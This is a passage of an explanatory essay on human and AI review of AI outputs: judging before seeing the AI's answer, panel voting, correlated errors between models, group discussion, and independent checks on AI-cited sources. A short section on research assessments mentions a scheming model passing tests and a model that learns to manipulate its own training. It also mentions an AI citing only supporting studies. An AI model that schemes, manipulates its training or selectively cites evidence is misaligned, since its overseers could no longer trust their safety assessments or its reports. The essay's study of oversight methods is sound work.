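Experiments with medical professionals have produced three different results on whether it helps to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who answered before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers afterwards. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its findings from the start were slightly more accurate overall, though they also accepted more of its mistakes.

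In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, by contrast, physicians made the best diagnoses when they saw the AI's advice after making their own first diagnosis. Those who saw it from the start did less well, and those without AI did worst. The physicians thought aloud, and those who judged first studied the patient's information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. Unlike the veterinary radiologists, they were also better at telling good advice from bad when they judged first.

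*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) is a randomised trial with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnosis with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who made their own judgement first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points.

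One possible explanation is that judging first always reduces the AI's influence, but makes people more discerning only if they then examine its reasoning. The veterinary radiologists had no reasoning to examine because they saw only findings and confidence scores. This doesn't explain the results of Everett and colleagues, whose AI gave reasons, although it was also strong enough that following it was usually a good idea.

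Even if judging first makes people reject good and bad advice alike, it can be worthwhile when the purpose is to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose it raises accuracy by *x* percentage points where the AI is wrong and lowers it by *y* points where the AI is right. If accepting a wrong answer costs *k* times as much as rejecting a right one, judging first pays when

*k*(1 − *a*)*x* > *ay*.

For an AI that is right 95% of the time, *x* must be more than 19 times as large as *y* if accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one. If accepting a wrong answer is 100 times as harmful, *x* only has to be more than about a fifth of *y*. A procedure that is worth using in a safety review might therefore be a mistake in a routine clinic.

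Judging first may also take more time, though the veterinary radiologists who did so took no longer than the others. Everett and colleagues found that it added about a minute to cases that took ten or eleven minutes, or a minute and a half when they left out the doctors who hadn't followed instructions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that users often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome. A busy team may therefore look for ways round them.

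A code reviewer has to see an AI's program to judge it, but the review tool could hide the AI's summary, the AI's claim that all tests pass and any automated review until the reviewer has recorded a view. The reviewer could also write down what a correct program would have to do before reading the AI's version. But hiding the verdict won't help much if the reviewer can guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone assessing whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned. That person may expect the model to be trustworthy because it is so capable at everything else.

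The AI shouldn't see the reviewer's answer first either. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that it still leaned towards the doctor's answer. A reviewer who treated the AI's agreement as a second opinion would partly be counting their own opinion twice. It is safest to run the AI without access to the reviewer's judgement.

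Recording first judgements also lets an organisation measure over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that the informative cases are those where the person and the AI initially disagree. Switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one is over-reliance, and keeping a wrong answer when the AI's is right is under-reliance. When the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person would have followed the AI if they had disagreed. Without a record of first judgements, an organisation can't separate these cases from the informative ones.

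## Do several reviewers judge better than one, and should they talk?

An organisation that records each reviewer's own judgement can also give the same output to several people and combine their verdicts. Whether the extra reviewers are worth paying for depends mostly on whether they make different mistakes.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority vote is when one of two answers is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under those assumptions, the majority vote of an odd-sized group becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching 100%.

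If each of three reviewers is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 75%, three reviewers reach 84% and five reach 90%, by the same arithmetic as for the flashing lights in the rat experiment.

Real panels gain less from extra reviewers than they would if the reviewers' errors were independent. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings. With independent errors, the majority verdict would have been right about 90% of the time, but it was right only 80.6% of the time.

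People can make the same mistake without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists causes that can lead separate voters to the same answer, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. Two fact-checkers who find the same misleading web page will probably both be wrong, even if they work in different countries.

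Adding reviewers also helps less when items vary in difficulty. Extra votes add little on a sentence that nearly everyone judges correctly, and they make the majority more likely to be wrong on a sentence that misleads most people. The table compares three sets of items. In each set, the average reviewer is right 75% of the time, and reviewers' errors on any given item are independent.

| Majority of | Every item: 75% | Half the items: 95%; half: 55% | Four-fifths: 85%; one-fifth: 35% |
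|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 81% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% | 83% |
| Very many | 100% | 100% | 80% |

With five reviewers, both uneven sets come close to the 80.6% that Jain and colleagues found. In the last column, a panel of seven does best, at 83%. Larger panels do slightly worse because they choose the wrong answer to the misleading items more often.

Voting helped more on the 280 sentences that the AI fact-checker was unsure about. Individual raters who saw its evidence were right on 75.1% of them, and the majority vote of those raters was right on 84.5%. These sentences may have been more alike in difficulty than the full set, though the raters also had more practice by then.

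### The effective number of reviewers

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information correlated answers contain. Suppose the errors of *n* reviewers all have the same variance, σ², and every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of their average error is then σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*. For *m* independent reviewers it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

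*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.4 are therefore worth 1.9 independent ones. Adding more reviewers can never raise that number above 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here.

| Reviewers | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 | Worth, if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 21 | 7.0 | 2.3 |

The formula treats all pairs of reviewers alike, so it can mislead when two share a background and a third doesn't. It also describes the error of an average and doesn't determine how often a majority vote is right. Both uneven sets in the earlier table have an error correlation of 0.21, so under the formula five reviewers are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones in each set. Yet the majority vote of a very large panel would be right on every item in one set and on only 80% in the other.

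To estimate the correlation, an organisation needs the correct answers and several reviewers' verdicts on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that the estimate for a panel of AI judges stabilised after about 200 items.

Kohli used nine AI models from seven developers as judges of whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges of the same quality. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since the models in each of the three most closely correlated pairs came from different companies.

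Kohli estimates that ten human answers to the same questions were worth between four and six independent ones. This comparison favours people because it treated the most common answer among 100 human annotators as correct. Kohli also drew the human answers from pooled totals, so the estimate leaves out any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes as each other.

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The 21 AI judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked product data for online shops, were worth only about 2.6 votes but beat every individual judge. Running the same model repeatedly adds much less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model scored 46.3% on its own and 48.2% by majority vote over five runs.

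The effective number also depends on what the panel is for. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) estimated that 32 AI judges were worth about two votes for choosing the correct label, but between 2.3 and 3.8 for reproducing the spread of human opinion. An organisation may therefore need a different panel to learn how much people disagree about an output than to get a single verdict.

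More elaborate ways of combining answers can't replace independence. Kohli tried giving more weight to the more accurate judges and estimating each judge's typical errors, but neither method recovered more than 11% of the lost accuracy. Because a single extreme score can shift an average a long way, *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) proposes a form of median that tolerates failures by almost half of the panel. A median would also protect a human panel from a reviewer who misread the scoring scale, but not from a bias that most of the panel shared.

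### Voting on rare faults

Condorcet's assumption that each voter is usually right has to hold for faulty outputs as well as for outputs in general. If each reviewer misses most faults, reviewers who decide by majority vote will miss even more.

The testers in Anthropic's permission experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The table shows how three independent reviewers would perform at that detection rate, and how they would perform with the 60% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate from earlier examples.

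| Rule | Detection, starting from 13.6% | Detection, starting from 60% | False alarms, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 13.6% | 60% | 5% |
| Majority of three flags it | 5% | 65% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three flags it | 36% | 94% | 14% |
| All three flag it | 0.3% | 22% | 0.01% |

Majority voting mainly removes false alarms. If a missed fault is much worse than a wasted check, acting when any one reviewer objects is better. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 20 faults, that rule would miss about one fault instead of eight, but raise 140 false alarms instead of 49. The improvement would be smaller if the reviewers' errors were correlated.

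Breast-screening programmes face the same choice. In many European countries, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, a practice called double reading. Calling a woman back whenever either reader is suspicious finds more cancers but alarms more healthy women, so many programmes send disagreements to a third reader or a discussion. In a 2008 review, Paul Taylor and Henry Potts found that double reading with this kind of arbitration detected slightly more cancers than single reading and called back fewer women. The third reader sees only the disputed cases, which are a small share of the total.

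In software inspection, adding reviewers can quickly stop helping. In the 1990s Adam Porter, Harvey Siy and colleagues varied the number of reviewers in 88 code inspections on a commercial project at Lucent Technologies. Teams of two found more faults than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. Reviewers may have tended to miss the same faults, or they may have prepared less carefully because they expected others to catch what they missed. The study covered one kind of software and one company's staff, so two may not be the right number elsewhere.

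Those inspections also ended in a meeting. Lawrence Votta, one of the researchers, had earlier reported that reviewers found only about 4% of the faults in meetings, because they had already found the rest while reading alone. Later studies reported larger gains from meetings, so the value of meeting probably depends on what reviewers do beforehand and what kind of fault they are looking for.

### Problems with answers that people can demonstrate

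Discussion helps most when someone who has the right answer can prove it to the others. Psychologists often study this with the Wason selection task. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. Participants must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most choose the vowel and the even number. The correct choice is the vowel and the odd number, because a vowel behind the odd number would break the rule and no letter behind the even number could.

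*Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* cites three comparisons of people working alone and in groups, in which success rose from 9% to 70%, from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%. The much larger *DeliData* (2021) collected 500 text-chat discussions in groups of two to five and found a smaller rise, from 11% before discussion to 33% afterwards.

Groups could reach 33% just by adopting the answer of any member who had already solved the puzzle. If 11% of people solve it alone, a random group of three contains a solver about 30% of the time, and a group of four about 37%. But adopting a member's answer can't explain a rise from 9% to 70%, because even a group of six would contain a solver only 43% of the time. Some groups in that experiment must have worked out an answer that none of their members started with.

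*The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* calls the general pattern "truth wins". It occurs when people share a way to prove an answer right or wrong, so that the strength of an argument matters more than the speaker's confidence. One member can then correct a mistaken majority, which could not happen if the group only voted.

A code reviewer who has a test that makes the program fail can convince three colleagues in a minute. If the reviewer has only a vague sense that the design is unsafe, the others may talk them out of the worry even when it is justified.

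Groups also did better on a problem about climate policy. In *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, 38% of people working alone chose the right answer, compared with 65% of pairs and 75% of larger groups. The samples were small enough that the result for pairs could be chance. When members of the pairs then answered privately, only 52.5% were right, the same as before they talked. A correct joint decision therefore doesn't prove that both people understood it.

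### Facts that stay unsaid

Groups are bad at sharing facts that only one member knows, although this is another case where discussion should help. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that most of the best candidate's strengths were each known to only one member, 18% of the groups did. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because no member can work out the right answer without learning what the others know.

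Probability is part of the explanation. If anyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four members know will come up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows. People also tend to argue for the choice they favoured at the start, and the facts they have in common all support that choice. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the solution than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

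The same thing could easily happen in a safety assessment. Suppose three reviewers have all read in a summary that a model is safe, and each has noticed a different oddity in a different set of logs. None of the oddities seems serious alone, so nobody raises them, although together they would justify delaying the release. Asking reviewers to write down their findings before the meeting, including those that seem minor, would at least put the facts in front of everyone.

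### Many small groups

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of discussion on 5,180 people at a live event in Buenos Aires. Working alone, they first estimated eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

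The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's initial estimates. A second chance to think doesn't explain this, because averages of the revised answers improved by less than 3% on questions people hadn't discussed. In a follow-up experiment with 100 people, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together, and rated explanations such as averaging their estimates much lower.

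However, using only one or two groups' answers was no better than averaging those groups' initial estimates. Discussion made people within a group agree more, but it moved different groups in different directions, so the groups' errors partly cancelled when the researchers averaged their answers. Averaging one person's revised answer from each of five groups worked even better, and beat the average of all 5,180 initial estimates.

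A company with twenty reviewers might therefore do better with four separate discussions than with one large meeting, but a company with only five can't count on any gain from having them confer. It is also unclear how well the result applies to AI review, because high and low guesses at a number can offset each other, which doesn't happen when reviewers miss a security hole.

### Exchanging reasons without a meeting

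In the 1950s researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method to let experts learn from one another without the social pressure of a meeting. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Each expert can then revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the coordinator usually takes the median as the group's answer.

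In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end. The experts agreed much more closely by then, but nobody could check whether their estimates had become more accurate.

In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed tests with checkable answers. Delphi panels were more accurate than simple combinations of individual answers in 12 of 16 comparisons, and more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in 5 of 8. Many of these studies used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are only moderate evidence about experts judging something difficult. The method would be slow for deciding whether to merge a code change. It seems best suited to questions such as the probability that a model is scheming,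 where reviewers have different reasons for their answers and a senior colleague's opinion could sway a meeting.

### Panels that read an AI debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested voting and discussion on a task closer to AI oversight. People recruited online chose between two statements about a technology such as nuclear fusion. They then read a debate between two copies of an AI model and chose again.

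The researchers later sorted 216 of these people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. They did this once with all votes counted equally and once with more weight given to people who said they were more confident.

| Correct group decisions | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

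Both gains come from comparing the same groups before and after the debate, so they don't measure how much voting adds to an individual's judgement. Single judges also improved, from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weighting by confidence changed the final score by only two groups out of 72, too few to show that it works better.

The increase fits the jury theorem. Individual accuracy rose by a net 13 percentage points, while group accuracy rose by 19. If individual accuracy went from about 45% to 58%, independent majority voting in groups of three would give almost exactly the equal-vote figures in the table. Voting makes a group less accurate than its individual members when their accuracy is below 50%, and more accurate when it is above.

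A group's accuracy still depended heavily on what its members believed at the start. When most members had started with a false general belief about the technology, such as that nobody had achieved controlled fusion, the group was right 42% of the time after the debate, compared with 83% when most had started with the true belief. Each figure comes from only 36 groups.

In a separate condition, 127 people discussed the question in small chat rooms for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. They were right 63.0% of the time before talking and 62.2% afterwards. Six people switched from wrong to right, and seven from right to wrong. Among those who started with the false general belief, confidence rose from 63 to 68 out of 100, although accuracy stayed at 48%. All the participants had read the same arguments and weren't allowed to look anything up, so they had little new information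 to share with each other and no way to demonstrate the answer. A few dozen short conversations can't rule out a modest benefit, but the result is what the earlier research would predict.

### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also ran panels of three and seven AI judges. They prompted some judges to hold a true belief about the topic and others to hold a false one. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others mixed five models with different assigned personalities.

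Diversity made much more difference than panel size. After discussion, mixed panels of three were right 63.1% of the time and mixed panels of seven 64.3%, compared with 50.0% and 48.1% for panels of copies. Mixed panels were already more accurate before discussion, but discussion widened the gap for panels of seven. It raised the accuracy of the mixed panels by six points and slightly lowered that of the copies, though the fall could be chance.

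Among the copies, judges tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of three, judges who were alone in holding the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while those alone in holding the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In mixed panels of three, lone judges abandoned right answers 19% of the time and corrected wrong ones 26% of the time, though the difference from the copies could be due to chance. Requiring a panel of copies to reach consensus lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%. *SLMJury* (2026) also found that discussion didn't help on a different task, in which small AI models judged whether answers were correct. No discussion group did better than its strongest member had done alone.

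Carro and colleagues describe their panel results as preliminary. The mixed panels differed from the copies in both their models and their assigned personalities, so it is unclear which difference helped. The researchers also didn't test voting by mixed panels. Judges told to hold a false belief may have refused to change their minds because they were following instructions. Human reviewers don't get their beliefs from a prompt, but people with the same training and briefing may be almost copies of one another, and requiring them to reach consensus could then do similar harm.

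## When does agreement between sources count as confirmation?

A reviewer working alone can also get second opinions by opening the sources an AI cites, searching the web or asking another model. If these all agree with the AI, the reviewer will usually feel more confident. The less likely that agreement would have been if the AI were wrong, the more confident they should be.

### What each report adds

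Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false. A source then reports that it is true, and the source is four times as likely to report this when the claim is true as when it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that the claim is true rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. Two more independent reports of the same quality raise the odds to 64:1 (4 × 4 × 4), or about 98%. But if the other two sources copied the first, like the disciple in Goldman's example, the odds stay at 4:1.

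Many sources are only partly independent. Suppose two sources are each right with probability *p* on yes-or-no questions, and the second copies the first with probability *c* and otherwise judges separately. If the second agrees with the first, its agreement multiplies the odds by

[*p* + *c*(1 − *p*)] / [(1 − *p*) + *cp*].

If *p* is 80%, the formula gives 4 when the second source never copies and 1.5 when it copies half the time. In this model, *c* is also the correlation between the two sources' errors, so the formula works for sources that never copy each other but tend to be wrong about the same questions, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook.

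### Independent witnesses

Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, explain independence with a detective story. One witness reports that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together, but this is little evidence that they are true if the witnesses agreed on the story beforehand, or if all three saw only the jacket and two guessed the rest. An independent witness reports what they observed, without being influenced by the other witnesses' reports or by the facts behind those reports.

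The statements in an AI's report can easily agree without confirming one another. If an agent sees one test pass and infers that the code works, the data were clean and the method was sound, its report makes four statements that all rest on one observation.

Bovens and Hartmann also give a formula for how far to believe a whole story. Each of *n* equally reliable, independent sources reports one statement. Write *x* for the probability that a source makes its report when the statement is false, divided by the probability that it does so when the statement is true. Write *a*ᵢ for the probability, before any reports, that exactly *i* of the statements are false. Then the probability that the whole story is true is

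*a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₙ*x*ⁿ).

Suppose there are three statements, *x* is ¼, and the whole story had a 10% chance of being true before the reports. If the statements must be all true or all false, the three reports raise that chance to 88%. If a false story could contain one, two or three false statements, with each number equally likely, they raise it only to 50%. The reports support a tightly connected story more strongly because it can be false only if every witness is wrong, whereas a loosely connected story can be false if just one is. This extra support depends on the witnesses being independent, so a report written entirely by one AI lacks it.

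Agreement also can't turn worthless reports into evidence. *Coherence & Confirmation* (Poston, 2021) describes proofs usually taken to show that agreement between reports adds nothing unless each report supports the claim on its own. Poston argues that these proofs have limitations, but the odds calculation gives the same result for independent reports, since three reports that each multiply the odds by 1 leave them unchanged.

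Agreement between independent sources can be more convincing when the detail they agree on is unlikely, an effect that Bovens and Hartmann discuss in *Testimony* (2003). If two strangers separately report the same licence plate, a coincidence is hard to believe because they could have named so many wrong plates. That reasoning fails if something leads both of them to the same wrong answer.

### How fact-checkers judge a website

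In 1991 the education researcher Sam Wineburg described how historians judge documents. According to *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025), he identified three habits: sourcing (asking who wrote a document and why), corroboration (comparing it with other documents) and contextualisation (considering the circumstances in which it was written).

These habits don't always carry over to the web. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford students evaluate live websites. One site belonged to the American College of Pediatricians, which sounds like a national professional body but has only a few hundred members, and which split from the 64,000-member American Academy of Pediatrics over adoption by same-sex couples. Another site, which argued against raising the minimum wage, claimed to be the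 project of a nonpartisan research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the institute.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for judging the splinter group's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average time before leaving its first page, among those who left | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
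| Score for finding out who ran the wage site (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The fact-checkers succeeded by reading less of each site and opening new tabs to look up what other people had written about the organisation, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. Most of the historians judged the splinter group's site mainly by what they read on it. Seven of the ten commented on the references at the bottom of the group's article, which made it seem more legitimate to them. One historian searched for information about the wage site, but phrased the search so badly that every result came from the organisation under investigation.

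The groups were small, and the tasks suited people who investigate websites for a living. Still, someone reviewing a well-referenced AI report could easily make the historians' mistake of treating references that the author chose as independent support.

### Teaching people to look elsewhere

Students can learn lateral reading, though the gains vary. *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) reports on a randomised trial with about 500 high school students. Those who took six 50-minute lessons doubled their scores at spotting dubious websites, but still earned only half the possible points. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compares 136 college students who took similar lessons with 94 who didn't. Those who took the lessons were more likely to read laterally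 and to judge correctly whether information was trustworthy.

Fendt and colleagues combined 64 controlled studies of ways to teach source checking. The average gain was 0.42 standard deviations, and lateral reading had the largest effects. But the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a loss of 0.33 to a gain of 1.17. The benefit may also fade. In *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, a trial with 2,666 German adults, training produced small improvements, but two weeks later the trained groups were no longer clearly ahead of the others.

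Searching for other reports of the same claim can make people's judgement worse. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people judged recent news articles. In the first four, encouraging people to search online made them about 20% more likely to believe false or misleading articles. In one experiment, people rated an article, searched and then rated it again. Among those who had first rated a false article as false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had first rated one as true changed their answer to false.

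Part of the explanation may be that low-quality news sites often reuse each other's stories, as Aslett and colleagues note, so a search for a false claim can return several articles that all repeat it. In their fifth experiment, which used software to record search results, the harm was concentrated among people who got low-quality results. The German trial found no such harm from teaching people to search for claims, so good instruction may prevent it. A reviewer who finds five articles supporting an AI's claim should trace them to their origins before counting them as five independent sources.

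### Citations chosen by the AI

A reviewer who opens an AI's citations can check whether the sources exist and support the claim, but can't tell from them what the AI left out.

Suppose researchers have published 20 independent studies of a question. Each has an 80% chance of supporting a claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Three supporting studies picked at random would raise even odds to 64 to 1, as in the first example. But suppose the AI reads all 20 and cites three that support the claim. If the claim is true, the AI will almost certainly find at least three. If the claim is false, it still has a 79% chance of finding them. The three citations raise the odds only to about 1.26 to 1, a probability of 56%, even though all three are genuine.

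The reviewer can recover much of the lost information by asking how many studies there were and what the others found, or by searching for them separately. The quoted evidence that helped raters in the fact-checking experiment has the same limitation.

### Asking the same model again

A model that gives the same answer 50 times may be repeating the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult questions, 50 per question in each run. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of runs. In those runs, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time.

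This shows that a model can be very consistent on questions it can't answer, though error rates may differ for current models because GPT-4.1 dates from 2025. Repetition still has some use, because in all 12 of Ding's comparisons, answers that the models gave more consistently were somewhat more likely to be right. If a model contradicts itself, the reviewer has a good reason to look closer.

### Mistakes that different models share

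Asking a different model is better, but often not by much. In the safety tasks described earlier, Shi and colleagues found that errors correlated at 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between a model and a group of three unassisted people. The table puts these figures into the formula for partly independent sources, assuming each source is right 80% of the time and the odds start out even.

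| Error correlation between the two sources | Agreement multiplies the odds by | Probability that the claim is true when both support it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4 | 94% |
| 0.41 (people and a model) | 1.7 | 87% |
| 0.60 (two models) | 1.4 | 84% |
| 1 (a copy) | 1 | 80% |

People may lose some of this advantage if they see the AI's suggestions first, as the assisted raters in that study seemed to.

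More accurate models tend to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. When one model judges another, it marks their shared mistakes as correct, so it overrates models that are less accurate than itself.

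The pattern continues in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges were each 92% accurate and their errors were independent, the second judge's agreement would multiply the odds that the first was right by 11.5. With a correlation of 0.56, it multiplies them by only 1.6.

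Hossain and colleagues also tried smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models, but they were right only 66% of the time. Because their errors are so different, agreement from one of them would multiply the odds by about 1.5, roughly as much as agreement from a stronger model that tends to make the same mistakes.

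Some of the correlation may come from faulty answer keys. If 3 of every 100 reference answers are wrong, models that answer those questions correctly will all seem to make the same mistakes. For a model marked wrong on only 8 of every 100 questions, that would be a large share of its apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the key barely changed the correlation in their main group of judges, but those judges were the less accurate models, for which a few bad labels matter less.

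Other tests also found that different models make many of the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), where models made rough estimates of quantities, thirty estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. By the same formula, thirty from one model would be worth about 1.1. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that an auditor from another developer's model family shared as many errors with the model it was checking as an auditor from the same family did.

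Agreement between models can still be a good sign that an answer is right. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that it can work better than a model trained to check reasoning. On 198 science questions, the whole panel agreed on a wrong answer only six times, and two of those were not real errors. The other four came from shared conventions or assumptions, such as reporting a quantity of heat per mole when the question required something else. More votes from similar models would not have exposed those errors.

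### Ten papers with one hidden assumption

The same problem can affect a body of research in which every paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes ten papers, each offering evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten assume that the persona selection model, a theory of how agents behave, is correct. Anyone who treats the papers as independent in a safety assessment will be far too confident in the result.

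A calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose that, if the theory is right, a safe model always passes each paper's test and a scheming one passes half the time. If the odds of scheming start out even, ten passes reduce the chance to about 0.1%. Now suppose the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case any model would pass every test. The chance of scheming after ten passes is then about 9%. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it, because a scheming model would still pass their tests if the theory were wrong. A single test that didn't depend on the theory could reduce it much more.

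Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such correlations. AI agents share weights, training data and reward models; human reviewers share biases; and research projects share methods and assumptions. Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal the problem, because a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. New AI abilities can also create correlations suddenly. If a model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that relies on it being unable to may be wrong at once.

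Human research has these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse in AI research because the agents are more alike and can produce far more papers. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but the measured correlations between models support part of it.

One proposed remedy is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that records how pieces of evidence depend on one another. It can include only the dependencies that someone has noticed. Another is to base the assessment on a few key papers, but if an AI agent selects them, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement. A third is to have an agent produce a small set of new studies that captures what the whole collection established. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, and its success would measure how much of those conclusions the new studies had preserved.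 People could check a small set more thoroughly, but a set that faithfully preserved the original conclusions might also preserve any assumption they shared.

### Choosing an independent check

The table ranks common checks from most to least independent of the AI's original answer. The order in the middle is debatable and will vary from case to case.

| Check | What it may still share with the AI's answer |
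|---|---|
| A formal proof that a computer verifies | The AI's translation of the claim into formal language |
| An experiment rerun with new code and data | The original design and assumptions |
| A source the reviewer found separately | An earlier article that both relied on |
| An expert who hasn't seen the AI's answer | Mistaken beliefs common in the field |
| A source the AI cited | The AI's choice of what to include |
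| A different model that hasn't seen the answer | Training data and common misconceptions |
| The same model, asked again | Almost everything |

How much a check confirms depends on how it is done. Rerunning an experiment with the AI's own code will show whether the AI invented the results, but it will repeat any bug in the code. A different model that reads the first model's argument before answering may be little better as a check than a copy of the first model.

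Anyone combining sources also has to weigh their independence against their accuracy. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a larger, more independent panel that included the weaker models.

Even highly correlated checks are useful when they disagree, because at least one of them must be wrong. A reviewer can ask a second model about every claim in a long report, investigate the disagreements, and save slower, more independent checks for claims where the models agree but a mistake would be serious.

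## Do checklists, rubrics and structured analysis improve review?

Even a reviewer with good, independent evidence may overlook part of it when reaching a verdict, or weigh it differently from one day to the next. Structured methods are meant to prevent this. A checklist makes reviewers look at every item. A rubric, or scoring guide, makes them score parts of the work before judging the whole. A formula combines the scores the same way every time. Other methods make reviewers consider explanations besides the one they favour.

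### Scatter and shared error

Suppose several reviewers score a report that deserves 50 out of 100. If their scores average 60, they share an error of 10 points. Their individual scores also vary around 60, and the standard deviation measures this scatter. The two combine as follows:

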